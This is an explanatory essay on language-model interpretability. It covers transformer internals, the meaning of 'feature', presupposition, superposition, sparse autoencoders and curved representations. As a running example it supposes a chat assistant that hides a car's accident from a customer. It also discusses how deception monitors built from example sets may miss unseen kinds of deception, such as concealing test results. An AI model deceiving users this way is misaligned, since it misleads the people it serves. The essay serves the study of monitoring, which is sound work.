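# Describing language model cognition at a high level, and whether questions about features make sense

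## How a transformer processes text

Large language models are neural networks that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run on them. A developer can print out every number the network computes, but the numbers come without labels. Researchers in a field called interpretability study these numbers and mostly describe what they find in more familiar words. They report that a model has a feature for deception or for Spanish, or that its feature for being tested was active at a certain moment. Such reports rely on several assumptions about what a model is: that it has parts that can stand for something, that these parts switch on at a place and a time, and that the resulting states belong to someone or something. How safe those assumptions are depends partly on how the network processes a sentence.

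Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A short prompt can illustrate how they work. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, uses the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model's top continuation is "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so if the model uses anything corresponding to it, it does so in the computation between them.

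### From text to vectors

Before the network processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, and each has a number. The pieces don't have to be meaningful. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. The splits differ between models because they depend on the text developers used to build the vocabulary. The tokenizer in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), built from a corpus with extra Korean, averages 5.40 bytes per token on general Korean text, while the best international model in the comparison averages 4.36.

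A token's position is its place in the sequence. If we assume for simplicity that each word of the legs prompt is one token, the prompt has eleven positions, from "The" at the first to "is" at the eleventh.

The network looks up each token in a learned table, the embedding, and gets back a vector, which is a long list of numbers. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a model with a vocabulary of 200,064 tokens, vectors of 3,072 numbers and 62 layers. In that model the legs prompt would start out as eleven vectors, or 33,792 numbers. At this point the vector for "is" is the same as it would be in any other text, and contains no information about legs or webs.

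### Inside a layer

From here on, the network keeps one vector at each position, called the residual stream, and changes it layer by layer. Most interpretability researchers now use the description of the stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. The stream at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. The stream itself does no computing. What one layer writes stays there for later layers to use unless one of them cancels it by adding the opposite, and the paper reports hints that some components do this.

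A layer has two parts, and the first is attention, which copies information between positions. It consists of a number of heads (48 in MiniMax-M2) that work side by side. Each head multiplies the stream at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "is", the head compares the query at "is" with the key at each position up to and including "is":

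score = (query · key) / √d

Here d is the number of entries in the key, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. For example, "webs" might get a weight of 0.7, "legs" 0.2, and all the others together 0.1. The head averages the values using those weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds the product to the stream at "is". The queries and keys determine where information comes from, and the values determine what gets copied. In most current models, the scores also depend on word order because the queries and keys are rotated by an angle that depends on position.

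No position can use information from later positions, so the vector at "animal" is the same whether the sentence continues with "that spins webs" or "that barks". This limits where in the prompt a feature for spiders could be active.

A feed-forward network follows attention and handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the intermediate vector are the neurons, and Elhage and colleagues note that a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Many recent models split the feed-forward network into blocks called experts and use only a few at a time. MiniMax-M2 has 256 experts in each layer and uses 8 for each token.

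Put together, and with h for the stream at one position, a layer does this:

1. h becomes h + attention(h and the streams at earlier positions)
2. h becomes h + feed-forward(h)

(Both parts work on a rescaled copy of h, which keeps the numbers in a workable range.)

Some new models change the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a transformer whose residual connections form several parallel streams that mix as they run through the network. The model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a weighted sum, with weights computed separately for each token. Anyone who says that information is "in the residual stream" of such a model has to specify which stream or weighting they mean. These models still have positions, layers, attention and feed-forward parts.

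After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at "is" by the unembedding matrix. This yields one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and "8" gets the highest. The whole computation, from the tokens so far to these probabilities, is one forward pass.

### Sampling and the cache

A forward pass produces only probabilities, so a program outside the network has to pick each token of the text. It may always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. It then appends the chosen token to the sequence, and the network runs again to predict the next one. A 300-token answer takes about 300 of these steps.

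Earlier positions cannot depend on later ones, so when "8" is added at the twelfth position, nothing at the first eleven changes. Attention at the new position needs only the keys and values of the earlier ones. The software keeps these in memory, in the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. The cache holds a great deal that no reader of the text could see, but all of it follows from the text and the network's fixed numbers, so anyone who has both can delete the cache and compute it again.

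Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, checked this on six small models, with 135 million to 4 billion learned numbers each. They generated 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without it, by greedy decoding, and got identical tokens every time. This result follows from the equations, because a key or a value is the stream at some position multiplied by a fixed matrix, with the rotation then applied to keys. In some layers, each position can use only a limited window of recent text, and the keys there can depend on a token's place within the window, so one has to store that place as well.

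On real hardware, "the same numbers" may not be exactly the same, because computers round, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add things up. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorKV*, rebuilt keys and values that matched the originals to the last bit, but only with the same software routines, numerical precision and division of the text into chunks. When they divided the text differently, logits moved by as much as 1.25. A change of that size in the gap between two tokens' logits changes the odds between them by a factor of about 3.5, so when two candidates are close, rounding alone can decide which is more likely. This rounding noise doesn't give the model an extra store of information.

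Each step therefore adds only the chosen token, and keys and values that could be recomputed, to what the next step can use. If the program drew "8" from a distribution in which "eight" was nearly as likely, the text records the "8" but not how likely "eight" was.

### Weights, activations and training

The matrices in all these steps are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every user and input. MiniMax-M2 has 229.9 billion weights and uses 9.8 billion of them on any one token. Activations are the numbers the network computes on a particular input: the streams, queries, keys, values and neuron outputs. While the model is processing a soup recipe, whatever enables it to answer the legs question is still in the weights, though there may be no trace of it in the activations. People say that a model "knows" something when it is stored in the weights and also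 when it is present in the activations, and these two claims need different evidence.

Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which for MiniMax-M2 was 29.2 trillion tokens. The resulting base model continues whatever document it is given, and it may well follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would. Post-training then changes the weights but not the architecture. According to Keller and Eisenmann, it usually includes examples of instructions that the model should follow, people's ratings of which answers they prefer, and, for "reasoning" models, practice in writing out intermediate steps before the answer.

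A post-trained model still works by predicting the next token. It receives a chat as one long sequence of tokens, with special markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and it produces the reply by continuing that sequence. But post-training changes more than the wording of replies. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compared a post-trained model with its base model and found signs of the assistant's reactions, such as concern about safety, at positions where the model was still processing the user's message. A finding about a base model may therefore not hold for the assistant built on it, and vice versa.

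### Reading and changing activations

Researchers can connect activations with things a person would recognise either by reading the activations or by changing them and seeing what happens.

The standard tool for reading activations is a probe, a simple classifier that takes them as input. To make one for spiders, a researcher runs the model on many texts, some about spiders and some not, records the activations at a chosen layer, and trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also works on new texts, the activations at that layer contain information that correlates with a text being about spiders. This doesn't show that the model uses that information, and the probe may have picked up a related topic, such as webs, that happened to separate the two sets of texts.

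An intervention changes activations in the middle of a forward pass and lets the rest of the pass run as usual. The main kinds support different claims:

- **Steering** adds a vector v to the stream, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. If the output turns to spiders, then a push in that direction is enough to produce the effect. The model may never use that direction on its own, and a very strong push creates activations that no ordinary text would.
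- **Ablation** removes something, for instance by setting a head's output to zero or by taking out the part of h that lies along v. If the model then gets the legs question wrong, it needed that part for the answer, provided that the removal did not simply damage everything. If nothing changes, some other part of the network may be doing the same job.
- **Patching** replaces activations with those from a run on a different prompt. If the answer changes to the one that belongs to the other prompt, then what differs between the two runs at that place accounts for the difference in the answer.

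The Anthropic researchers used a variant of patching on the legs prompt. They had found one direction in the stream associated with the word "spider" and another associated with "ant". They swapped the amounts of the two at every position, changing nothing else, and the top answer went from "8" to "6". Across 50 prompts that also depend on an unspoken middle step, such swaps put the expected new answer first in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. This is fairly strong evidence that these models often work out the animal as a step toward the number, and that the directions carry at least part of that step. Because the swap often failed, it is weaker evidence about any single new prompt.

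Three common questions about the inside of a model are whether it has a feature for spiders, whether it was thinking of spiders when it got to "webs", and whether it believes that spiders have eight legs. A researcher could have every weight and activation on file, along with the results of every intervention above, and still not know how to answer, because "feature", "thinking of" and "believe" do not name quantities that the network computes. Someone first has to specify which facts about weights, activations or behaviour would make each answer true.

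## What a question about a feature takes for granted

France has no king, so nobody can truthfully answer "yes" to the question "Is the king of France wise?" "No" is a poor answer too, because it suggests that France has a king who isn't wise. The British philosopher P. F. Strawson used this example in 1950 to argue that some sentences take something for granted without stating it. "The king of France is wise" presupposes that France has a king. Since it has none, Strawson held that the sentence is neither true nor false. *Presuppositions, negation, and existence* quotes him as saying that the question of its truth "simply doesn't arise".

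The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* applies the idea to questions, using a definition from the logicians Belnap and Steel. Under their definition, a question presupposes a statement if it can have a true answer only when that statement is true. "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" has two direct answers, yes and no, and both require that the meeting took place. If it didn't, the right reply is to say so. Logicians call that reply a corrective answer, and most of them don't count it as a direct answer.

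Bertrand Russell had taken a different view in *On Denoting* (1905). For him, the existence of a king is part of what the sentence states, so every statement about the present king of France is false. Cohen (2008), in *Strawson*, regards the gap between true and false as the key weakness of Strawson's theory. But both sides have to distinguish two meanings of a denial. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011), someone who says that the knave didn't steal the tarts may mean that he is innocent, or that there is no knave. Similarly, "the deception feature isn't active" may mean that researchers measured the feature and found it inactive, or that no such feature exists. A safety team that mistakes the second meaning for the first will wrongly think it has evidence of honesty.

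Hedging a sentence doesn't remove its presuppositions. "The deception feature may be active" and "if the deception feature is active, block the reply" both presuppose that there is a deception feature, just as "the deception feature is active" does. Linguists use this to test for presuppositions. If an implication usually remains when the sentence is negated, turned into a question or put after "if", it is probably a presupposition.

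Sometimes a plain "no" is a fine answer even though a presupposition has failed. Strawson noticed that "The king of France is behind that door" strikes people as false, and *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* reports the linguist Kai von Fintel's explanation that such a sentence also contains a second untruth, which doesn't depend on whether France has a king. Questions about features can work the same way. If a filter outside the network wrote a reply, we can answer "no" when asked whether the deception feature caused it, whether or not the network has such a feature.

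What people presuppose also depends on what they have already agreed. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker held that speakers, more than sentences, have presuppositions. Suppose a research team uses "the deception feature" as a nickname for direction number 4,071 in a particular file. For them, "is it active?" is an easy question about a number. But a manager or journalist who hears the answer may mistake it for a claim about deception.

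### Five assumptions

Imagine that a chat assistant tells a customer that a used car has never been in an accident, although the seller's notes in its prompt mention one. An engineer asks, "Is the model's deception feature active?" In the sense the engineer probably intends, a yes or no is only correct if five things hold:

1. **There is a unit to find.** The engineer assumes that the network has one deception feature whether or not anyone looks for it, and that a different method would find the same one. Yet researchers who use sparse autoencoders (small networks that rebuild activations from a few directions in a large dictionary) get more units or fewer depending on settings they choose, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add that a direction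 which steers a model toward refusing requests may be only one of several internal structures for refusal.
2. **It is active at a place and a time.** The engineer could mean the position of "accident" in the seller's notes, the end of the customer's question, or any token of the reply, and any layer at each of them. Someone also has to decide how large a number counts as "active".
3. **It has a content, and the content is deception.** A unit that responds to the false claim about the car might stand for deception, for falsehood, for sales talk or for the topic of accidents. Philosophers ask the same thing about animals and people: what makes an internal state represent cats, and not dogs or cat-shaped things?
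4. **It has a role in the computation.** The engineer assumes that the unit helps to produce the reply. This can fail even where a probe works well. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of BERT, an early transformer. A probe read the parts of speech off its activations with over 97% accuracy, but when other researchers removed the information that such probes use, BERT predicted words almost as well as before.
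5. **It is a state of the model.** If the customer had asked for a play about a dishonest car dealer, the lie would belong to the dealer. In an ordinary chat, the speaker is the assistant, a character whose words the network produces. Williams and colleagues treat it as an open problem whether current models have the cognitive states that lying requires.

The sections that follow test these assumptions in this order.

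Most of these assumptions come from particular words in the question. "The" implies a single unit, "is active" a place and time, "deception" the unit's content, and "the model's" that the unit belongs to the model. Someone who answers "The model's deception feature isn't active" still makes all four assumptions. The assumption about a role is harder to trace, because it could come only from the word "feature", and whether it does depends on what the speaker means by that word.

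### What "feature" can mean

Lawrence Chan, a former researcher in mechanistic interpretability (the study of how neural networks compute their outputs), distinguishes three uses of the word "feature".

When someone asks for a definition, researchers tend to say that features are the primitives of the algorithm that the network implements. They have decompiling in mind, where a programmer starts from the machine code of a finished program and tries to recover the variables in its source. A deception feature in this sense would be a variable in the network's own program. Chan's objection is that there may be no single clean program to recover, and that people might not find or understand it if there were. As far as he knows, the only features that researchers can definitely call primitives come from toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, and even there he and his colleagues revised their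 account of how one tiny network does modular addition. (He adds that he has not fully kept up with the literature.)

He finds that in practice people instead use "feature" to mean a salient property of the input that the model represents in a form researchers can manipulate to change its behaviour in a sensible way. For example, a model could have a feature for text being in Spanish even if nobody knew what algorithm the model followed, and even if no neat algorithm existed. "Salient" presumably means salient to researchers, so what counts as a feature depends partly on human interests.

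Theorists often use neither definition and simply assume that features exist. To study superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, they typically build a small artificial network and supply the features as its inputs. This is a reasonable way to study how a network would compress a given list of features, but it can't show whether a chat model has a feature for deception, because the theorists assume the list from the start.

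The word "feature" is also ambiguous between a property of the input and something inside the network. Chan's practical definition makes a feature a property of the input. Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in the network's activation space whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Williams and colleagues trace such mismatches to a failure to separate the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the internal state that represents something, and the content is what it represents. In the prompt about the animal that spins webs, the vehicle is a direction in the residual stream, and its content, if the interpretation is right, is spiders.

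The phrase "the deception feature is active" combines vehicle and content, since "deception" can describe only the content and "active" only the vehicle. Claims that a feature lies along a straight line in activation space or takes up two dimensions are also about the vehicle. The vehicle can be active even when nobody is deceiving anyone, for instance while the model summarises a crime novel.

Williams and colleagues argue that the distinction also separates two lines of research. One is to find out which contents a model represents, such as whether it represents facts about causes in the world or only patterns in how people use words. The other is to find out what the vehicles are, when they correspond to single neurons, and how vehicles for objects and properties combine into vehicles for whole facts. Progress on one may not advance the other. For example, a researcher might establish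 that a model keeps track of the user's language without knowing which activations carry that information.

Even calling a newly extracted direction a "vehicle" assumes too much, because a vehicle by definition represents something. Lewis Smith, another interpretability researcher, distinguishes atoms from features. An atom is a direction in activation space, whether or not it means anything. Calling it a feature adds the claim that it does mean something, which needs evidence. Most papers don't make this distinction. Joshi and colleagues list four things that researchers call features: single neurons, directions, the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and the nodes of a circuit, meaning a part of the network that accounts for some behaviour. They use the word for any subspace of the model's representations and leave it to experiment whether a given subspace is meaningful, so their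 "feature" is close to Smith's "atom".

Whether a claim about features is true can depend on which definition of "feature" is used. Barez and colleagues write that sparse autoencoders break activations into thousands of features, "though many extracted features may be non-causal or illusory". Suppose that researchers extract 1,000 directions, remove each in turn, and find that removing 300 of them has no effect on anything the model does. If "feature" means an entry in the dictionary, then many extracted features are non-causal. If it means a structure that is causally relevant to a concept, as the same survey says a few pages later, the sentence can't be true, because a non-causal feature would be a contradiction. The same problem arises if a feature is a representation whose manipulation changes behaviour, as Chan's practical definition requires, or a primitive of the algorithm, since a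 primitive has to play a part in the algorithm.

Barez and colleagues almost certainly mean candidate features, and they describe existing methods as approximations. In Smith's terms, they could say that many extracted atoms may not be features. That wording would not require changing any experiments, and it would stop readers from counting 1,000 features where the evidence supports at most 700.

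### One layer described in three ways

Even the strictest definition of features, as the primitives of the algorithm, may not give researchers a single list. In Chan's example, developers train a model to name four kinds of object in pictures: blue eggs ("bleggs"), blue cubes ("blubes"), red eggs ("reggs") and red cubes ("rubes"). Researchers then examine one layer on twenty pictures. The layer represents whether the object is red or blue and whether it is a cube or an egg, and the next layer uses this to choose the word. Colour and shape account for most of what the network does, but other properties matter a little. For instance, a furry surface makes "blegg" more likely, and a slightly translucent one makes "blube" more likely.

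One can say that the layer has two features (redness and cubeness), four (one for each kind of object), or twenty (one for each picture). Two seems right, especially if someone wrote the weights by hand with redness and cubeness in mind.

A little algebra, which is not in Chan's version, makes it clear why the numbers alone don't decide between two and four. Let u be the direction for red and v the direction for cube, perpendicular and of length one, with blue as minus u and egg as minus v. Leaving fur and translucency aside, the layer's vector for each object is:

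| Object | Word | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube | rube | u + v |
| Red egg | regg | u − v |
| Blue cube | blube | −u + v |
| Blue egg | blegg | −u − v |

The vector u + v is a sum of two property features. It is also a single direction, and so a perfectly good rube feature. The next layer can't break the tie if it works by simple multiplication. Say it scores the word "rube" by multiplying the incoming vector h by u + v. Then

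h · (u + v) = h · u + h · v

On the left, the network compares the object with a stored rube. On the right, it adds up redness and cubeness. Either way, a red cube scores 2, a red egg or a blue cube scores 0, and a blue egg scores −2.

Interventions give the two-property description an advantage. Adding 2u to the vector for a blegg gives the vector for a regg, and adding 2u to the vector for a blube gives the vector for a rube. Anyone who thinks in terms of colour and shape would expect the same edit to work in both cases, since both change blue to red. With a list of four objects, the edits are "take away blegg, add regg" and "take away blube, add rube", and it is just a coincidence that they come to the same vector. The two-property description also covers objects the researchers haven't tried, such as pyramids. If the network really treats colour separately, subtracting 2u should make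 it treat a red pyramid as blue.

A sparse autoencoder may still return the longer list. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active units, and a red cube needs two property units but only one object unit. Inside a larger network, the longer list may also be more accurate. If bleggs tend to be furry, their vector gains a fur component and no longer lies in the plane of u and v, so two property features would miss that component. Chan thinks it plausible that the autoencoder moves from two properties to four objects and finally to one unit per picture, with perfect reconstruction, as researchers enlarge the dictionary. This is a conjecture about a made-up case, but it fits how real dictionaries split into finer units as they grow.

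He also argues that the longer lists are useful. Software testers often divide possible inputs into groups that they expect a program to treat alike, and then test each group. Researchers can do the same with the four object features. If they can confirm that the internals are similar within each group and quite different between groups, they can examine four cases instead of every possible picture to check, say, whether an attacker could fool the model. The list of twenty doesn't cover a twenty-first picture, but it is a complete account where researchers can check every input that matters. Such a list is also the right kind of account for some knowledge. For example, a model has probably memorised celebrities' birth dates one by one, and no compact rule would produce them.

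### Features on a spectrum

Chan concludes that features lie on a spectrum, with memorised cases at one end, groups of similar inputs in the middle, and the primitives of the network's computation at the other. In early 2024 he still argued that sparse autoencoders wouldn't be useful if they only sorted inputs into cases. He now thinks people can use "feature" for anything on the spectrum, provided they know which kind they mean. When a discussion gets confused, he recommends asking what the network computes and which components would appear in a compact description of that computation suited to the purpose.

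This gives a good answer to "how many features does the layer have?", which is two, four or twenty, depending on the description. The answer to "is the rube feature active?" also depends on the description. For a red cube, the answer is yes on the four-object description. On the two-property description, the layer has no rube feature, so the proper reply is to correct the question and say that redness and cubeness are both active. The engineer's question about the used car also needs a description, and becomes something like "on a description that sorts this layer's activations into deceptive and other cases, does this reply fall among the deceptive ones?" That question can have a true answer even if the network contains no deception feature apart from the description and doesn't use the grouping to write its replies.

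Williams and colleagues would not count this as a loss. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without supposing that one of these levels is the real one, and which level matters most depends largely on what the researcher wants to do. Williams and colleagues suggest treating networks the same way. On this view, the splitting of features in larger dictionaries is a problem only for people who assume there is one correct decomposition. This seems right, but a description that depends on a purpose is not arbitrary, and some descriptions are plainly bad. Sorting the twenty pictures by the day they were taken, for example, would not help researchers predict which word the network will choose.

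However, which description is right matters for the engineer's purpose. Joshi and colleagues ask whether someone who identifies a "deception feature" has discovered something the model really represents or constructed a useful fiction for predicting and steering it. They find that researchers often claim the first after demonstrating only the second. A useful fiction may be enough to sort familiar kinds of replies, but people who monitor models for deception mostly worry about kinds they haven't seen. Suppose a team builds its monitor from three groups of examples: hidden faults in cars, invented references and false claims about finished work. If the network has a general variable for deception, and the monitor reads it, the monitor may well catch a model that conceals a test result. If the network handles each kind of deception separately, the monitor could miss the concealment, even though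 it would have performed just as well on the team's examples. Chan himself says that where the features researchers extract differ from the ones the network uses, an algorithm built on the extracted features will probably generalise differently from the network.

So the spectrum supports narrower questions about deception but leaves the engineer's original question open. The engineer can ask whether the activations at the end of the customer's question resemble those from known deceptive replies, and whether the same intervention makes the model more honest in all of these cases. If one intervention worked across many unrelated kinds of deception, including kinds not used to find it, that would be evidence for a shared variable, as the single edit from blue to red is for colour.

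## Whether features are directions, and whether there is one correct list of them

When researchers look for a shared variable like this, they usually look for a direction. A linear probe learns one, steering adds one to the residual stream, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) returns thousands. This makes sense if networks store features as directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. The weak form of the hypothesis is that many features are directions, and the strong form is that all of them are. If only the weak form is true, the engineer with the used-car reply may find a deception direction, but failing to find one is little evidence that the model doesn't represent deception. If the strong form is true, the engineer could look for deception in a complete list of directions, which would cover everything the model represents.

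Good evidence supports the weak form. Swapping the "spider" and "ant" directions changed a model's answer from "8" to "6". An older example comes from vectors for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

"Linear" can mean two things here. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, Chris Olah writes that his team's earlier definition combined two claims. The first is that each feature is one-dimensional, meaning that it has a single direction and a strength. The second is that features add and scale, so two features that occur together give the sum of their vectors, and a more intense feature gives a longer vector. Olah thinks the second claim matters much more. A feature that needs two or more dimensions can still add and scale, so it would refute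 the strong form only if "linear" requires features to be one-dimensional.

### More features than dimensions

The residual stream of MiniMax-M2 has 3,072 numbers at each position, so at most 3,072 directions in it can all be perpendicular to each other. A model with a feature for every city, celebrity and programming error would need more directions than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent this many features by using directions that are almost perpendicular.

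The smallest interesting case has three features in a plane. Suppose they are Spanish, cooking and football, and their directions are unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two of these vectors is −½. The network stores a feature by adding its vector. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's vector and replaces a negative result with zero.

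| Active features | Stored vector | Dot products | After cutting off negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | w₁ | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Spanish and cooking | w₁ + w₂ | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If a text is in Spanish but is neither a recipe nor about football, the Spanish feature correctly reads 1. For a Spanish recipe, the Spanish and recipe features each read 0.5 instead of 1, and anyone who looks only at the Spanish reading can't distinguish the recipe from a text that is half as Spanish. For a Spanish recipe aimed at football fans, all three features read 0. The scheme works only if the features rarely occur together.

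Features interfere less when there are more dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of about 0.02 in magnitude, so one other active feature barely changes a reading. But random errors grow with the square root of their number, so with 100 other features active at full strength, the typical error is about 0.18. Superposition therefore depends on only a few features being active at once, and the main method for undoing it depends on the same condition.

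### What an SAE optimises

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a longer list of numbers z, one for each atom in the dictionary, and most of them are zero. The decoder then multiplies each atom by its number and adds up the results to get ĥ, an approximation of h:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the columns of W_dec are the atoms. Training adjusts both matrices and the two constant vectors b to minimise

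‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · S(z)

over many millions of activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. Without it, the SAE could set every number in z to zero and pay no penalty. The second term, S(z), penalises activity and is often simply the sum of the numbers in z. Without it, the SAE could rebuild h from a mixture of nearly all its atoms, and there would be little reason for any single atom to mean anything. The constant λ sets how much error is worth one less active atom. Developers also fix the length of each atom at one, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty for free by making the atoms longer and the numbers smaller.

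A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest numbers in z. Many versions add a third term that trains unused atoms to rebuild what the active ones miss.

None of these terms rewards an atom for matching a human concept or for being used in the network's computation. Researchers hope that sparsity will produce both, but sometimes it can't. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only rebuilds activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, if lies and sales talk always occurred together in the training text, a single atom for both would rebuild the activations as well as two separate atoms, with fewer active atoms.

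### Smith's case against the strong form

Lewis Smith, who drew the distinction between atoms and features, worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind when he argued against the strong form. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. A list of atoms describes everything a network knows only if the network represents all of it explicitly, in separate internal states, as a spreadsheet holds a figure in a cell.
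2. No system can work entirely like that. Suppose a chess program picks a legal move by consulting an internal picture of the board. It still has to pick a move on the internal board, which is much the same problem. At some point the program must simply apply the rules, without looking up a further representation of how to apply them. Smith follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in calling such knowledge tacit.
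3. Finding many explicit features doesn't show that the rest of the network's knowledge is explicit too. Researchers have mostly looked for directions, and the directions they found are examples that fit the hypothesis.
4. So the success of the search supports the weak form and leaves the strong form as speculation. Smith thinks it is probably false.

The second step convincingly shows that any system must have some tacit knowledge, but not how much. A defender of the strong form could agree that the rules for using features are tacit in the weights and still maintain that every intermediate result is a direction in the activations. Smith answers that a tacit process doesn't have to produce an explicit record of what it is working out, though it often may. The argument about chess can't settle which of them is right about deception, because that depends on the particular network.

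Smith has a separate doubt about monosemanticity, the assumption that each atom has one meaning that people can understand. A network could store everything as directions and still break this assumption. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which does a simple job but doesn't stand for anything in the input or output. Someone who studied only the texts on which the counter was active would struggle to interpret it. It is also unclear what counts as one meaning. "Dog" could be seen as a simple concept or as a combination of breeds, so we don't know whether a network should have an atom for dogs, for greyhounds or for both.

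An atom's role can also change with context. Smith found atoms that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural when small models handled relative clauses. Many of the same atoms looked more specialised when he examined the texts from a whole dataset that activated them most. He concludes that an atom's meaning depends on how the network uses it, so a fixed label may be wrong even if it fits the texts that activate the atom most.

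He accepts that the weak form has considerable support, thinks SAEs have been useful, and doesn't claim that his arguments invalidate any existing result. He isn't sure how many researchers firmly believe the strong form, but he objects that some research plans depend on it even so, especially the plan to list every feature in a model and check whether each is safe.

### Features that curve

Some features don't fit on a line for a simpler reason. The days of the week repeat, so a straight line that lists them in order has to put two consecutive days, such as Sunday and Monday, at opposite ends. A circle keeps all consecutive days next to each other, but it takes two dimensions. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

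Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for similar shapes in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They wrote sentences that differed mainly in one respect, such as a temperature, an age, a colour or a day, and examined the dimensions in which the activations varied most. The days formed a cycle, and the colours lay on a curved surface with hue running around it. When the researchers gradually moved activations from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. This suggests that the model uses the positions between the days, and that the shape isn't just an accident of how they plotted the data.

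The most detailed case is the prediction of line breaks. Many documents have lines of a fixed maximum width, and a model that continues one has to predict when each line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one prompt, the lines have at most 50 characters, and the last one so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", but adding a space and that word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line. A shorter word such as "tin" would fit. The model receives text as tokens rather than characters, so it has to keep a count of the characters in the line.

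After the first layer, a linear probe accounts for 98.5% of the variation in this count, but the activations don't simply move along one direction as the line fills up. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie on a twisting curve that looks like a helix from some angles, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. They see this shape as a compromise, because a single dimension wouldn't keep the counts far enough apart, while a separate dimension for each count would use more dimensions than necessary.

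They then tested whether the model uses the curve. Removing the subspace that contains it made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the average for 42 characters with the average for other counts, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. Changing only the six dimensions changed whether the model started a new line.

A linear probe succeeds when a property can be read off along some line. This is possible for many curves too, so the probe's success doesn't show that the feature is a line. On the one-dimensional reading, the days and the character count are counterexamples to the strong form. On Olah's preferred reading they may not be, because a whole curve can be added to other features and can grow or shrink in strength. Every point on the curve also gives a direction, so someone who looks for a direction for "exactly 42 characters"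 will find one. But there are infinitely many such directions, and a smooth curve gives no reason to pick out a few of them as the real features.

The SAE-like dictionary that Gurnee and colleagues used has ten atoms for the count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. Usually two are active at a time, and mixing neighbouring atoms reproduces all 150 averages quite closely. So the model has ten count features or one curved feature, depending on the description. The researchers consider the two descriptions equivalent here and use both, though they note that the ten atoms break one simple movement into many small interactions.

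Bhalla and colleagues call this arrangement tiling, since each atom covers one stretch of the curve. An SAE could instead use a small group of atoms that together span the space around the curve and are all active everywhere on it. They found that SAEs mix the two solutions, with redundant atoms and uneven coverage. They think this explains why steering with a single atom is often unreliable, because pushing along one atom takes the activation off the curve. They propose grouping atoms by how often they are active together or exclude each other. This recovered the original shapes in tests on artificial data. On real models, they consider it the best available option but not a reliable one.

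### Bigger dictionaries

Researchers choose how many atoms an SAE has, but larger dictionaries might still eventually settle on one list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its units can't be broken down further. Most of their experiments used eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 atoms, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model.

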